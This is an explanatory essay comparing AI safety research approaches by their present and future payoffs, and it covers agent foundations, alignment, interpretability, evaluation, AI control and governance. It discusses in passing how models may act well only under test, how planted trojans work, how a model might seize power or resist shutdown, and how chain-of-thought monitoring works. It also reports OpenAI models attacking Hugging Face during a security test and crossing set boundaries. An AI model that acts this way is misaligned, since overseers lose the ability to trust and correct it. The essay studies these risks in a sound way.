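# Comparing AI safety approaches by their near-term and long-term payoffs

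## What does it mean for AI safety work to pay off now or later?

AI safety researchers try to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. Some of their work concerns systems that people already use, and some concerns far more capable systems that don't exist yet and may never exist. Researchers and money are scarce, so companies, universities and funders have to choose which work to support. They disagree partly because they have different views about which work will help and when.

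Two imagined cases show how much the timing of the payoff can vary. In the first, a team at a software company wants its chatbot to make fewer false statements. Chatbots run on large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce text of their own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that such models still invent citations, biographies and facts. The team can count the errors, change the training and count again. If the number falls, users are better off the same month. In the second case, a theorist studies agents that nobody can build. She asks what a system that reasoned almost perfectly would do if it could foresee that its makers might switch it off, and whether any design would make it accept being switched off. She has no such system to test. Her results may matter enormously in some later decade, or not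 at all.

AI developers face a version of this choice. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out Google DeepMind's safety strategy in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They note that some approaches could offer general theoretical guarantees but may not be ready in time, while others are rougher and rely on experiments but are ready sooner. They mostly choose methods that engineers could add to today's systems at short notice, because they think very powerful AI may come soon.

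### Basic terms

The present payoff of a piece of safety work is its benefit for present systems, meaning AI systems that researchers can test today. Its future payoff is its benefit for transformative AI or superintelligence, two terms that need some care.

In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the funder then called the Open Philanthropy Project, Karnofsky (2016) defined "transformative AI" as AI that brings about a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He added a more detailed test that a system can pass in any of three ways. It could do all the work of human scientists, unaided, in developing a technology that drives such a change. It could do the jobs that made up most of the world's full-time employment in 2016, or over half of the world's wages, at roughly the cost of a human worker. Or it could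 be a technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that drives the change itself. Karnofsky admits that this still leaves a lot to judgement. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) compares four definitions in use at the time and finds all of them somewhat ambiguous, since nobody has said what would count as "comparable to the industrial revolution". A rough definition is enough for comparing safety work: AI capable enough to change civilisation, for example by doubling the rate of technological progress, or by being able to take over if its goals went wrong.

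Superintelligence, a stronger notion than transformative AI, means AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. A system could be transformative without being superintelligent, for example by greatly speeding up a few important sciences while remaining poor at much else. Shah and colleagues plan for a level in between, systems that match or exceed the top one per cent of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks, and leave the new risks of superintelligence to later research. So saying that a method will help with future AI can mean quite different things, and the method might work at one level and be useless at the next.

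Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. People disagree about whose intentions should count; Bengio and colleagues list developers, users, particular communities and society as a whole. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) still describes alignment as unsolved, in the sense that companies have no clear method for training models that reliably pursue the goals their developers intend.

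Alignment also matters to the chatbot team. Shah and colleagues separate mistakes, where a system causes harm without knowing it, from misalignment, where it knowingly acts against the developer's intent. One of their examples of misalignment is a system that gives confident answers that pass human checking, even though it has the information to tell they are wrong. A chatbot that invents a citation out of ignorance makes a mistake. If it invents one because it has learned that a pleasing falsehood scores better than the truth, the team has a small, present-day case of the problem that worries the theorist.

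A paradigm is the set of techniques people use to build AI at a given time. Today developers mainly use large neural networks, programs with a vast number of adjustable values, and train them by gradient descent, which shifts those values step by step to reduce the network's errors. Shah and colleagues trace the current paradigm to three ideas: using ever more computation and data, relying on learning and search to turn these into abilities, and finding algorithms that use them more efficiently. They assume it will last for the foreseeable future. Much safety work on present systems implicitly relies on the same assumption.

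### The main approaches

The field contains a good many lines of work, each with its own account of how it makes AI safer. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, survey most of them. In a sentence each, the main ones are:

- Robustness and reliability research tries to keep systems working properly on unusual inputs, including inputs that an attacker has designed to make them fail.
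- Evaluation measures what a system can do and how it tends to behave, for instance whether it will give instructions for making a dangerous chemical.
- Training from human feedback adjusts a model towards the outputs that people prefer.
- Interpretability tries to understand what happens inside a neural network, so that people do not have to rely on its outward behaviour alone.
- Scalable oversight looks for ways to supervise systems that know or can do more than their supervisors, for example by letting two systems debate an answer in front of a human judge.
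- AI control takes for granted that a model may be misaligned and limits the damage it could do, through monitoring and restricted access.
- Agent foundations is theoretical research on how an ideal or very capable agent reasons, and on how one could be made safe.
- Work on social harms deals with bias, loss of privacy, misinformation and similar effects of AI in use.
- Governance research designs the rules and institutions under which people develop and use AI.

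Not everyone would classify all of these as AI safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini find that safety researchers often speak as if their field dealt only with catastrophic risks from future systems, which sidelines bias and privacy. They argue that the field should include any project that aims to reduce harm from AI, and should judge each on its merits. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) similarly argues that the recent focus on existential risk, meaning risk to humanity's survival, has overshadowed decades of engineering work on robust and reliable systems.

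### What "near-term" and "long-term" run together

People usually describe this divide as one between near-term and long-term work. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) examined how writers on AI and society used these labels and found that they combine four separate dimensions, each a matter of degree. The dimensions are capabilities (whether the work concerns current AI or much more advanced AI), impacts (whether it concerns immediate effects or effects far into the future), certainty (whether the problem is well understood or speculative) and extremity (whether the work addresses effects of every size or prioritizes very large ones).

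Capabilities and impacts both concern time, the first when a system exists and the second when people feel its effects. Certainty and extremity describe the effects themselves, and Prunkl and Whittlestone treat them mainly as motives for choosing a topic. The AI researcher Andrew Ng appealed to certainty when he compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, where nobody has set foot. Funders who look for the largest possible effects are motivated by extremity. The two motives conflict because the most extreme effects tend to be the most speculative, and Prunkl and Whittlestone suspect that this conflict causes much of the split between the camps.

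Even a single author can switch between dimensions without noticing. In a 2017 guide to careers in AI policy, Miles Brundage defined near-term issues by date, as those society is grappling with today, and long-term issues by capability, as those that arise mostly when AI is much more advanced. Under these definitions, an issue can easily be both near-term and long-term, or neither.

The confusion has also muddled real arguments. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had warned that superintelligence could threaten humanity's existence, and in 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni replied by citing a survey in which experts did not expect such AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell pointed out that Bostrom's argument never assumed superintelligence was near. On Prunkl and Whittlestone's reading, Etzioni and Bostrom disagreed about how important and how feasible it was to work on the risk at that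 point, which a survey about dates could not settle.

Little has improved since. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) cites Aidan Gomez, head of the AI company Cohere, who used "existential threats", "doomsday scenarios" and "long-term risks" interchangeably and contrasted them with "immediate" and "tangible" ones. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes a debate that keeps returning to the same points, between an "AI ethics" camp concerned with immediate effects and an "AI safety" camp concerned with existential threats.

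The dimensions are more useful when applied to actual work. The placements below are rough, and people in each line of work might disagree with them.

| Work | System | When people feel the effects | Certainty | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer false statements from a chatbot | Present | Within weeks | High: the team can count errors | Small in each case, spread over many users |
| Less bias in an algorithm that screens job applicants | Present | At once, perhaps for decades | High for today's decisions, lower for lasting inequality | Moderate, or large if the inequality hardens |
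| Fewer accidents with self-driving cars | Present | At once, and again later if the method suits stronger systems | High for cars, low for later systems | Individual lives now, possibly far more later |
| A theory of agents nobody can build | Future | Only once such agents exist | Low | Up to the survival of humanity |

Three of the four rows concern present systems, but only the chatbot work looks near-term on nearly every count. The screening algorithm shows how a current system can have effects that outlast it. Prunkl and Whittlestone ask whether injustices that current algorithms reinforce could become irreversible, and whether applications that need large amounts of data are already changing what people regard as private. They think researchers have neglected such questions because they don't fit the usual labels.

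Still, a lasting effect isn't necessarily a future payoff. A fairer screening algorithm could improve lives for decades without making transformative AI safer. To make it safer, something from today's work has to carry over to the later systems: a method, a finding, or perhaps a habit of holding the owners of such systems to account. The self-driving car is the clearer case, because a technique for handling situations absent from its training might also work for systems with much wider powers. The chatbot team's work could also have a future payoff if its way of reducing falsehoods worked on a model with more knowledge than its checkers.

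### How safety today relates to existential safety

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, examined how technical research could lower the risk of human extinction from AI, a goal they call existential safety. They think AI could endanger this goal without being superintelligent. Their threshold is "prepotent" AI, which roughly means AI that transforms the world and that people, even acting together, could not switch off or could switch off only with great difficulty. They then describe three relations between existential safety and the problems of present systems.

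Their first claim is that using the AI of 2020 posed no existential risk, because the systems were too limited in what they could do and where people applied them. Each new generation of systems needs a new judgement.

The second relation concerns safety problems in the ordinary sense, such as the danger that self-driving cars pose to individual lives. Solutions to these problems could improve existential safety if they also work for more powerful AI, but those that work now and fail later could make matters worse by giving people a false sense of security. Critch and Krueger give the example of turning a machine off when it malfunctions, which works well for many simple machines. It stops working once a system is so deeply embedded in, say, food distribution that no government could accept the harm of shutting it down, or once the system plans ahead to prevent the shutdown.

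Their third relation covers problems that many people would not call safety problems, such as fairness, accountability and transparency. An unfair algorithm rarely injures anyone directly. But if AI gains global influence, whether people govern it ethically could affect human survival, much as badly governed human institutions can endanger public safety now.

Critch and Krueger also separate the benefits of research from the benefits of deployment. Suppose researchers find out how to make one AI system serve one person faithfully. Later researchers who want many systems to serve many people can build on that result. But companies can also use it straight away, and release many such systems before anyone understands how they will interact. The discovery can therefore help later research while its deployment harms the world. Since the present and future payoffs of a piece of work need not have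 the same sign, a team cannot infer one from the other.

### A target that moves

What counts as "present" or "future" also changes over time. When Karnofsky defined transformative AI in 2016, he stressed the hypothetical possibility of AI systems doing substantial research unaided, to distinguish them from the systems of the time. Anyone working then on the safety of AI that writes most of a company's software, or runs part of its research, was doing long-term work by any of the usual definitions.

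Ten years later, Pistillo and colleagues report that AI agents write more than 90 per cent of the code added to the codebase of the AI company Anthropic. The share of the company's AI research and development led by such agents rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. These are Anthropic's own figures. People there still set the higher-level direction, so "unaided" remains an overstatement, but these agents are much closer to the systems imagined in 2016 than to those that existed then.

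Some benefits that researchers once promised for future systems should therefore have appeared by now, and we can check whether they did. The passage of time also reduces the value of the chatbot team's work, because its company will soon replace the current model, and anything the team did only for that model will no longer be useful.

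## What do supporters of each approach claim for their work?

To check whether promised benefits arrived, we need to know what supporters promised and why they expected today's work to matter for far more capable systems. The best-known statement of the case for agent foundations is *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, a set of papers that the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) put together in 2014 and 2015. Shah and colleagues make Google DeepMind's case for alignment and evaluation within the current paradigm, and give interpretability and governance supporting roles. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), Hendrycks and Mazeika argue for robustness and monitoring, and for experimental safety research in general. Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend work on present harms.

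The table condenses these claims. Some supporters state the assumptions in the last column openly, while others leave readers to infer them.

| Approach | Present payoff claimed | Future payoff claimed | What has to be true for the future payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | Little beyond clearer concepts | Basic theory for engineering a reliable superintelligence | Very capable systems resemble ideal agents, whatever people build them from |
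| Alignment within the current paradigm | Models that follow intentions more closely, and safeguards that developers can add at once | Oversight that still works when a model outperforms its supervisors | Developers go on building AI in roughly the same way, and abilities grow without large jumps |
| Interpretability | Explaining and steering a model's outputs | Catching deception that a model's behaviour would not reveal | Insights into today's networks also hold for new designs |
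| Robustness and monitoring | Fewer failures on strange or hostile inputs, and detection of misuse | Goals that a powerful AI cannot exploit, and warning of hidden behaviour | Today's attacks resemble the later problems |
| Capability and risk evaluation | Knowing whether a model needs safeguards before release | Warning early enough to prepare | Test scores track the ability to do harm |
| Governance | Shared standards that make it less tempting to cut corners | Rules and institutions that already work when the stakes are highest | Companies and states adopt the rules and keep to them under pressure |
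| Work on present harms | Less bias, misinformation and loss of privacy | Insight into larger versions of the same harms | Future catastrophes share causes with current harms, or grow out of them |

Supporters differ most on whether researchers need existing systems to study, whether future benefits come through techniques or through people, and whether work on present systems needs to offer any future benefit.

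### Theory or experiment

Because little was known about how people would build superintelligence, MIRI's researchers chose to develop the concepts and theory that seemed most likely to help engineers later. *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, by Soares and Fallenstein, lists the topics. One is logical uncertainty, or how an agent should reason about mathematical statements it hasn't had time to work out. Another is Vingean reflection, or how an agent can have grounds to trust a successor that is smarter than itself and whose actions it therefore can't predict in detail.

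The essay *Agent foundations*, by a researcher in the field, argues that agency doesn't depend on what an agent is made of, so researchers can study it with mathematics and philosophy alone, without a working system. The author admits that researchers still aren't sure which mathematical objects are the right ones, and that this makes the work harder.

Other researchers bet that very capable AI will come from roughly the techniques people already use. Paul Christiano called the resulting research "prosaic AI alignment" in a 2016 essay, which took seriously the possibility that people would build such AI without any new insight into the nature of intelligence. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) explained why an agent has to understand its user's intentions. An agent in a simulated world might find a brilliant solution that nobody had thought of, or it might exploit a bug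 in the simulator, and only what the user wanted distinguishes the two.

Shah and colleagues extend this idea to systems that surpass their supervisors. Developers would use AI to help people judge a model's outputs, train the model on the improved judgements, and identify the situations where it most needs them. If the model is still misaligned, AI control would serve as a second line of defence, with developers treating the model much as a security department might treat a suspect employee. The plan requires a lasting paradigm. It also requires that abilities don't jump suddenly while computing power and research effort grow gradually, because developers expect to find their mistakes by testing as they go.

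Hendrycks and Mazeika think abstract research on ideal agents gives up most of what makes research succeed. Experiments weed out bad ideas quickly, and purely theoretical work has no comparable check. They also argue that powerful AI will probably be a complex system, like brains and deep learning models, and that people usually discover what matters in such systems by accident, while working with them. Engineers rarely manage to design a large complex system from scratch. Those that work have grown out of simpler working systems, so Hendrycks and Mazeika expect safety to develop in stages too.

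They also doubt that theory would help anyone in time. They argue that it doesn't change the habits of the engineers who will build powerful AI, and that it encourages people to add safety at the end, when doing so costs more. In a crisis, policymakers would want tested solutions and would find only blueprints for systems that don't exist yet.

Hendrycks and Mazeika's last complaint is that theorists treat safety as a mathematical puzzle whose only acceptable answer is zero risk. They instead measure reliability in "nines". A system that succeeds with probability *p* has *k* = −log₁₀(1 − *p*) nines, so 90 per cent is one nine and 99.99 per cent is four. Experimenters can keep adding nines, and on a simple model in which existential catastrophes strike at random, each extra nine makes civilisation last ten times as long on average. The complaint is a little unfair to Soares and Fallenstein,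 who set aside part of their agenda for designs that tolerate errors.

Defenders of agent foundations reply that quick feedback is worth little if it comes from the wrong systems. As AI becomes more capable, it may become more like the ideal agents of the theory and less like the models that shaped experimenters' intuitions. A correct finding about a chatbot might then not apply to later systems. Many of these defenders want theory alongside experiments in case the experimental findings don't carry over. MIRI's *New paper* (2016) announced that its researchers would spend about half their time on alignment for advanced machine learning systems and the other half on the older agenda.

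Hendrycks and Mazeika concede to the theorists that earlier experiments lose much of their intellectual value if the paradigm changes, and that abstract work can clarify goals and reveal possible failures. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* proves that in a broad class of simple mathematical environments, the best strategies tend to gain power and keep options open. Hendrycks and Mazeika rate this paper as useful because it could persuade more researchers to take the danger seriously and could serve as a foundation for methods that limit it. So their objection applies most strongly to attempts to design a safe superintelligence on paper, and much less to theory that identifies a danger for experimenters to look for.

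### Techniques or people

Supporters of most experimental approaches claim that a technique or finding will carry over to future systems. Hendrycks and Mazeika advise researchers to look for "microcosms", small problems in present systems that share important features with the expected future ones. One of their examples is adversarial training, in which engineers train a network on inputs altered to cause the worst possible errors. This makes an image classifier harder to fool. Supporters hope the work will later help developers build measures of success that withstand attack, because a powerful AI that pursues a flawed measure will behave like an attacker and find every flaw. Hendrycks and Mazeika acknowledge that the kind of alteration researchers study now may turn out to be irrelevant for this purpose. Even the present payoff was modest when they wrote, because the method reduced accuracy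 and raised costs, and most image classifiers in use went without it.

Hendrycks and Mazeika make the same kind of case for detecting "trojans", which are behaviours that an attacker plants in a network and that stay hidden until a certain signal appears. A future system might similarly behave well until it was strong enough to stop doing so. Tools that find and remove trojans could help with this, though Hendrycks and Mazeika claim only "at least some chance" that the tools will transfer to such systems.

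Supporters of interpretability say it could help most with later systems that might deceive their testers. Many researchers try to reconstruct the computation inside a model, although some teams have since adopted more modest aims. Harding and Kirk-Giannini note that the future benefit depends on whether the insights hold for network designs other than the transformer, which present language models use.

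Supporters of evaluation say it provides information and time to act on it, though evaluation alone does not make a system safer. In the procedure Shah and colleagues describe, a developer chooses tasks that represent a dangerous ability, decides which score would signal danger, forecasts when models will reach that score and prepares safeguards by then. Once a model has the ability, a "red team" tries to defeat the safeguards. The developer gives this team advantages, such as full knowledge of the defences, because a real attacker may put in much more effort than the company's own staff.

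Other long-term benefits would come from influencing the people who build and regulate AI. Hendrycks and Mazeika point to the early Internet, whose designers left security out of many protocols, causing problems that users still face. They cite a report for the US Department of Defense which estimates that about three-quarters of safety-critical decisions come early in a system's development. Research can also produce tested ideas that are ready to use in a crisis. Methods for detecting unusual inputs, for example, might by then be simple and reliable enough for lawmakers to require them. Much of this influence would survive a change of paradigm, because it depends on what people have learned to expect and demand.

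Governance relies almost entirely on this route. Shah and colleagues call technical solutions "only half of the picture" and want broad agreement on standards, so that competition doesn't lower safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini mention a proposal to license models according to how much computation was used to train them. Regulators could apply such a rule to a far more capable system without understanding how it works, as long as computation still indicates danger reasonably well and governments are willing to enforce the rule against powerful companies.

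One weakness of claims about people and culture is that almost any project can make them. Hendrycks and Mazeika list "safety culture" among the benefits of adversarial training, text games that score an agent's morals, trojan detection and the theorem about power-seeking. If such different projects all have this benefit, it does little to help a funder choose between them.

### What AI safety is for

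Some supporters of work on present harms say it also has long-term benefits. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) suggests ways existing kinds of AI could worsen existential risks from sources researchers had already identified, even without superintelligence. But someone who wants to stop an algorithm from discriminating against job applicants may see no reason to make claims about transformative AI. People disagree about whether such work counts as AI safety research.

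Harding and Kirk-Giannini quote researchers who tie the field closely to catastrophe. A 2024 paper by David Dalrymple and colleagues describes "the AI safety problem" as the claim that sufficiently advanced AI may threaten humanity's survival or permanently disempower it. Richard Ngo, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, writes in his introduction to the field that its key concern is that people might build agents much more intelligent than themselves, whose goals conflict with their own.

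Shah and colleagues restrict their plan to severe harms because nobody can wait to observe such harms before deciding how to respond. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that some level of reliability is good enough for most risks, but that an existential catastrophe must not happen even once. These are good reasons to treat catastrophic risks differently and perhaps to spend more on them, but they don't show that other harms fall outside the field. Shah and colleagues themselves call the other risks important.

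Harding and Kirk-Giannini judge a definition of AI safety by whether it explains what existing safety research has in common and whether using it helps to reduce harm. They think a definition based on catastrophe fails the first test because most technical safety work consists of experiments on current models and has no special connection to catastrophe. For example, a language model can produce both hate speech and instructions for a bomb because of the text it was trained on.

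Harding and Kirk-Giannini worry that the second test would lead to gatekeeping. Two teams could run similar experiments, and only the team that described its results as a lesson about future systems would count as doing safety research. Companies could also advertise their concern for safety while resisting effective regulation. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also object to defining AI safety as just a kind of engineering, since this would exclude theoretical work on whether intelligent agents tend to seek power. Their broad definition includes both MIRI's work and research on bias.

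One worry is that catastrophic risks would then receive less attention. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that work on these risks would lose only its automatic priority and would still come first if it reduced harm more than other work did. They suspect that it wouldn't, but they give no estimate. A funder who accepts their definition in full therefore still has to decide how much harm each project would prevent.

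*AI Safety for Everyone*, by Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, sorts 383 papers by the problem they address. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh found them by searching two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research for papers on AI or machine learning that used words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and by adding papers linked by citation to 11 influential ones. The largest group dealt with noisy data and outliers. The smallest, on undesirable behaviour, included the few papers that discuss existential risk directly. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh fear that defining the field by existential risk drives away researchers with other motives, misleads the public and makes people who doubt the predictions resist safety measures in general.

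But their method affects the count. A search for "robust" finds many papers on making classifiers reliable, although the reviewers discarded papers that gave no clear safety motive. Much of the work on catastrophic risk appears as preprints or on forums such as LessWrong. The review left out the forums and included preprints only through the citation search, which Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge as a limitation. Their search also ended in November 2023. The count shows that there is a large literature on the safety of ordinary systems, but not how the field as a whole divides its effort.

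More recent evidence suggests that experts don't fall neatly into two camps. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to choose, from 24 kinds of risk, the three that concerned them most for 2025 to 2030. Only 26.8 per cent of them chose the most common answer, weapons and cyberattacks, followed by the centralization of power (23.5), disinformation and influence (22.1), and dangerous capabilities and loss of a shared reality (21.6 each). Several of these could count as present harms or future catastrophes, depending on their scale.

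### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harms?

In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" while AI posed risks today. *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes this demand. An opinion piece in the magazine Undark suggested that AI companies warn of a hypothetical threat because they give up much less that way than by dealing with the harm they already cause.

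Krakovna (2018), in *Is There a Trade-off Between Immediate and Longer-term AI Safety Efforts?*, asked which resources the two kinds of work might compete for. She saw little competition for money, because donors to long-term safety would be unlikely to fund work that didn't apply to advanced AI, and little for talent, because the long-term field was tiny and attracted people with different motives. She did see competition for media attention, but coverage of advanced AI had been so alarmist that she would have been happy for journalists to stop writing about superintelligence and cover current systems instead.

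Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested how coverage of AI's existential risks affects the public. They ran three preregistered online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. Participants read five headlines with short lead texts about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT rewrote real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not in tone.

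The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing existential catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines also distracted people from immediate risks, ratings of those risks should have fallen. The table shows the effect on those ratings, with p-values adjusted for the number of tests.

| Rating of immediate risks | Study | Scale | Effect of existential headlines | Adjusted p-value |
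|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact if they occur | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they occur | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

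Only the impact rating in the second study suggests that reading about existential risks distracts people from immediate ones. That result narrowly misses the usual significance threshold of 0.05, and the larger third study did not reproduce it. Participants also rated immediate risks as more likely than existential ones in every group, including the one that had just read about existential risks. This is fairly good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people care less about bias or misinformation.

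Hoes and Gilardi measured opinions after a single reading, but the critics' complaint also covers newspaper space and ministers' time, which are limited whatever the public worries about. In a University of Zurich news release, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. The main argument about money and talent is still Krakovna's, which was about the donors and researchers of 2018 and included no figures. It was plausible for donors who would never have paid for work on bias, but it is much less plausible for an AI company whose safety teams share one budget, or for a parliament with time to pass only one AI law.

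## Why might a method that works on present systems fail on later ones?

Supporters of experimental safety work mostly expect their methods or findings to carry over to far more capable systems. The methods or findings might not carry over if people start building AI in a different way, or if systems built in the same way become too capable for the old methods.

### Horses and cars

In 2018 a computer scientist who had just attended a workshop on AI safety used the horses of 1890s New York to illustrate the danger of a change in technique. The city had over a hundred thousand horses, which pulled everything from private cabs to double-decker buses. Their manure piled up in the streets, turned to dust in dry weather and ran into ground-floor apartments when it rained. Flies bred in it and spread typhoid fever. Most horses survived less than three years of work, and their owners often left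 the carcasses in the road.

Electric trolleys and cars solved the problem of horse waste by replacing the horses. As far as a city planner could see before then, the city could either restrict the number of horses or find ways of removing waste that would keep up with ever more of them. Restricting horses would have stalled the city's growth, so removing the waste looked like the only practical choice. Businesses sprang up to sweep crossings, cart manure away and turn carcasses into glue and fertilizer, but they only eased the problem.

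AI safety work could become obsolete in the same way. Sometimes the problem disappears, as the manure did. For example, many safety researchers want a reliable way to specify rewards for increasingly complicated tasks, but this matters only if developers keep training systems with rewards. In other cases the problem remains but the old solution no longer works. Cars injure pedestrians, as runaway horses did, but the measures that protected people from horses look nothing like airbags and traffic lights. Cars also brought new dangers, such as exhaust fumes, that nobody in the age of horses could have prepared for.

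This differs from the usual dispute about whether it is too early to work on superintelligence. In that dispute, sceptics say that superintelligence is decades away, and safety researchers reply that the problem may take decades to solve. An early start doesn't help much if the solutions depend on techniques that people will have abandoned by then. The 2018 argument lists features of machine learning that might change:

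- Developers train a system first and deploy it afterwards, instead of letting it go on learning in use.
- Systems learn by reinforcement learning, in which they try actions and receive rewards, one step at a time.
- The data come from a source that stays the same, and each example is independent of the others.
- An agent chooses from a fixed list of actions, whose effects its designer has specified.
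- Learning works by gradient descent or a similar gradual adjustment.
- A model has a fixed set of adjustable values.
- A system pursues separate, well-defined tasks or objectives.
- Probability theory describes how systems learn and draw conclusions.

Its author expected most of these to be obsolete within decades, though he admitted that this was only an intuition. He argued that anyone who thinks a feature might disappear should look for safety questions that matter and solutions that work both with and without it.

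Eight years later, gradient descent and reinforcement learning are still central. The idea of separate tasks has weakened, since one language model now handles many tasks that used to need their own systems. The horse story shows that a whole field of safety work can become irrelevant, but not how often this happens. Some of what people worked out for horses survived, including the rule that traffic keeps to one side of the road.

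Several colleagues told him in reply that safety research might survive a change of paradigm. He agreed about the most philosophical work but wasn't convinced about the more technical kind. A theorist who asks what it would take for an agent to accept being switched off assumes very little about how people will build the agent, so her question still applies under a new paradigm. But because she assumes so little, her answer may give engineers little to use in any particular system.

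### DeepMind's bet on the current paradigm

Shah and colleagues assume that the current paradigm will remain the dominant way to improve AI for the foreseeable future. They consider the objections that progress might stall before systems become dangerous, or that a new paradigm might replace the current one.

Shah and colleagues answer the first objection by arguing that AI has improved mainly through more computation, more data and better algorithms, and that all three can plausibly keep growing at their recent rates until about 2030. The computation used for the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year since 2010, whereas mobile phone adoption only doubled each year at its fastest. About every eight months, better algorithms have halved the computation that a language model needs to reach a given level of performance. Shah and colleagues also rely on a 2024 study by Sevilla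 and others, who looked for bottlenecks in electricity, chips, data and the speed at which networks can process data, and concluded that a training run in 2030 could use 10,000 times as much computation as the run for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

A new paradigm would also start far behind current methods. Companies have bought hardware and trained staff for them, and investors have little reason to back an unproven alternative while they keep improving. Shah and colleagues know of no rival that comes close to matching current methods. They concede that rising costs give investors some reason to look for something cheaper, and that many paradigm shifts have happened before.

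If progress stalled, as one objection holds, much of DeepMind's safety research would become less relevant, but so would the danger it addresses. If a new paradigm took over, as the other holds, many of the plans would no longer be appropriate and the company would have to rethink its approach. Shah and colleagues therefore don't think everyone should rely on their programme alone, and think that slower bets such as agent foundations also deserve investment.

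DeepMind's evidence is fairly strong, but it supports less than it may seem to, because DeepMind defines the paradigm very broadly. Its examples of a real departure include systems that hardly learn at all and computer emulations of human minds. Developers could abandon several features on the 2018 list, such as the separation between training and deployment, and still be working within the paradigm by that definition. A safety method that relied on an abandoned feature would fail anyway.

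Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* that AI continues to become more intelligent as developers use larger computers. If development stays on its current path, he expects the next few years to bring jumps in ability at least as large as those of the past three.

Some prominent researchers expect AI to advance through something other than language models. Yann LeCun, who helped found deep learning, considers language models a dead end and left Meta to build "world models" at his company AMI, as Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. He repeated this view in Paris in September 2026, according to Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine”* (2026). His proposed design would build an internal representation of its surroundings and anticipate how they change, whereas a language model mainly learns to predict the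 next word. AP's *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) reports that another computer scientist, Louis Castricato, began to feel he was hitting a dead end in his eighth year of studying language models.

Pachocki and LeCun both have a stake in the answer, since their companies have made opposite bets. LeCun's success wouldn't necessarily refute DeepMind's assumption, because a world model would still learn from large amounts of data. But it could make safety methods that depend on AI working through human language much less useful.

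### More capable systems of the same kind

Even if the techniques stay the same, a method can fail because the systems become more capable than the people who supervise them. Shah and colleagues calculate that the best chess program of 2024 would be expected to win 98.8 per cent of its games against the strongest human player in history. A person who had to approve each of the program's moves often couldn't tell a brilliant move from a bad one. Training from human feedback has the same weakness, because it can only reward what people recognise as good.

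DeepMind's plan to have AI help people judge a model's outputs relies on the hypothesis that hard questions break down into ones people can judge. Shah and colleagues think the plan could work for systems moderately more capable than their overseers, even if it would fail for superintelligence.

More capable systems may also recognise when someone is testing them. A model that behaves well only during tests would make a safety method look better than it is. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites early experimental evidence of such inflated results.

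The most serious difference is that testers can offer a model only a staged chance to seize power, because a real one would be too dangerous. The first real chance may come after deployment, for instance when a company has put thousands of copies in charge of its servers and security. Until then, a model that would take the chance might behave identically to one that wouldn't. Developers can often argue that present systems couldn't cause severe harm even if they tried, but Shah and colleagues warn that this argument "may stop applying soon".

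The gradual progress that DeepMind counts on offers only some protection here, because a system whose abilities have grown gradually can still suddenly gain the opportunity to use them when somebody gives it access.

Training can already fail to carry over to unfamiliar situations. In July 2026, during a security test, several of OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pachocki writes that the models respected one boundary by not manipulating people to gain access, but crossed others and acted against the spirit of values that OpenAI had taught them in other settings. He calls getting trained values to carry over to new situations the fundamental challenge of alignment, because smarter systems will meet situations increasingly unlike those in their training.

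### Reading a model's reasoning

Many recent language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Developers can have a second AI system read this text and flag signs of bad intentions. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) described such monitoring as a new opportunity for safety that might not last. Researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were among the paper's authors and endorsers.

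They gave two reasons why the method works. On hard tasks, a model has to write its reasoning down. Information within a transformer passes only from lower layers to higher ones, so a long series of steps has to go through the text, which serves as working memory. On easier tasks, the model doesn't need the text but tends to use it anyway. If developers reward only the final result, the model also has no direct incentive to make its reasoning look innocent.

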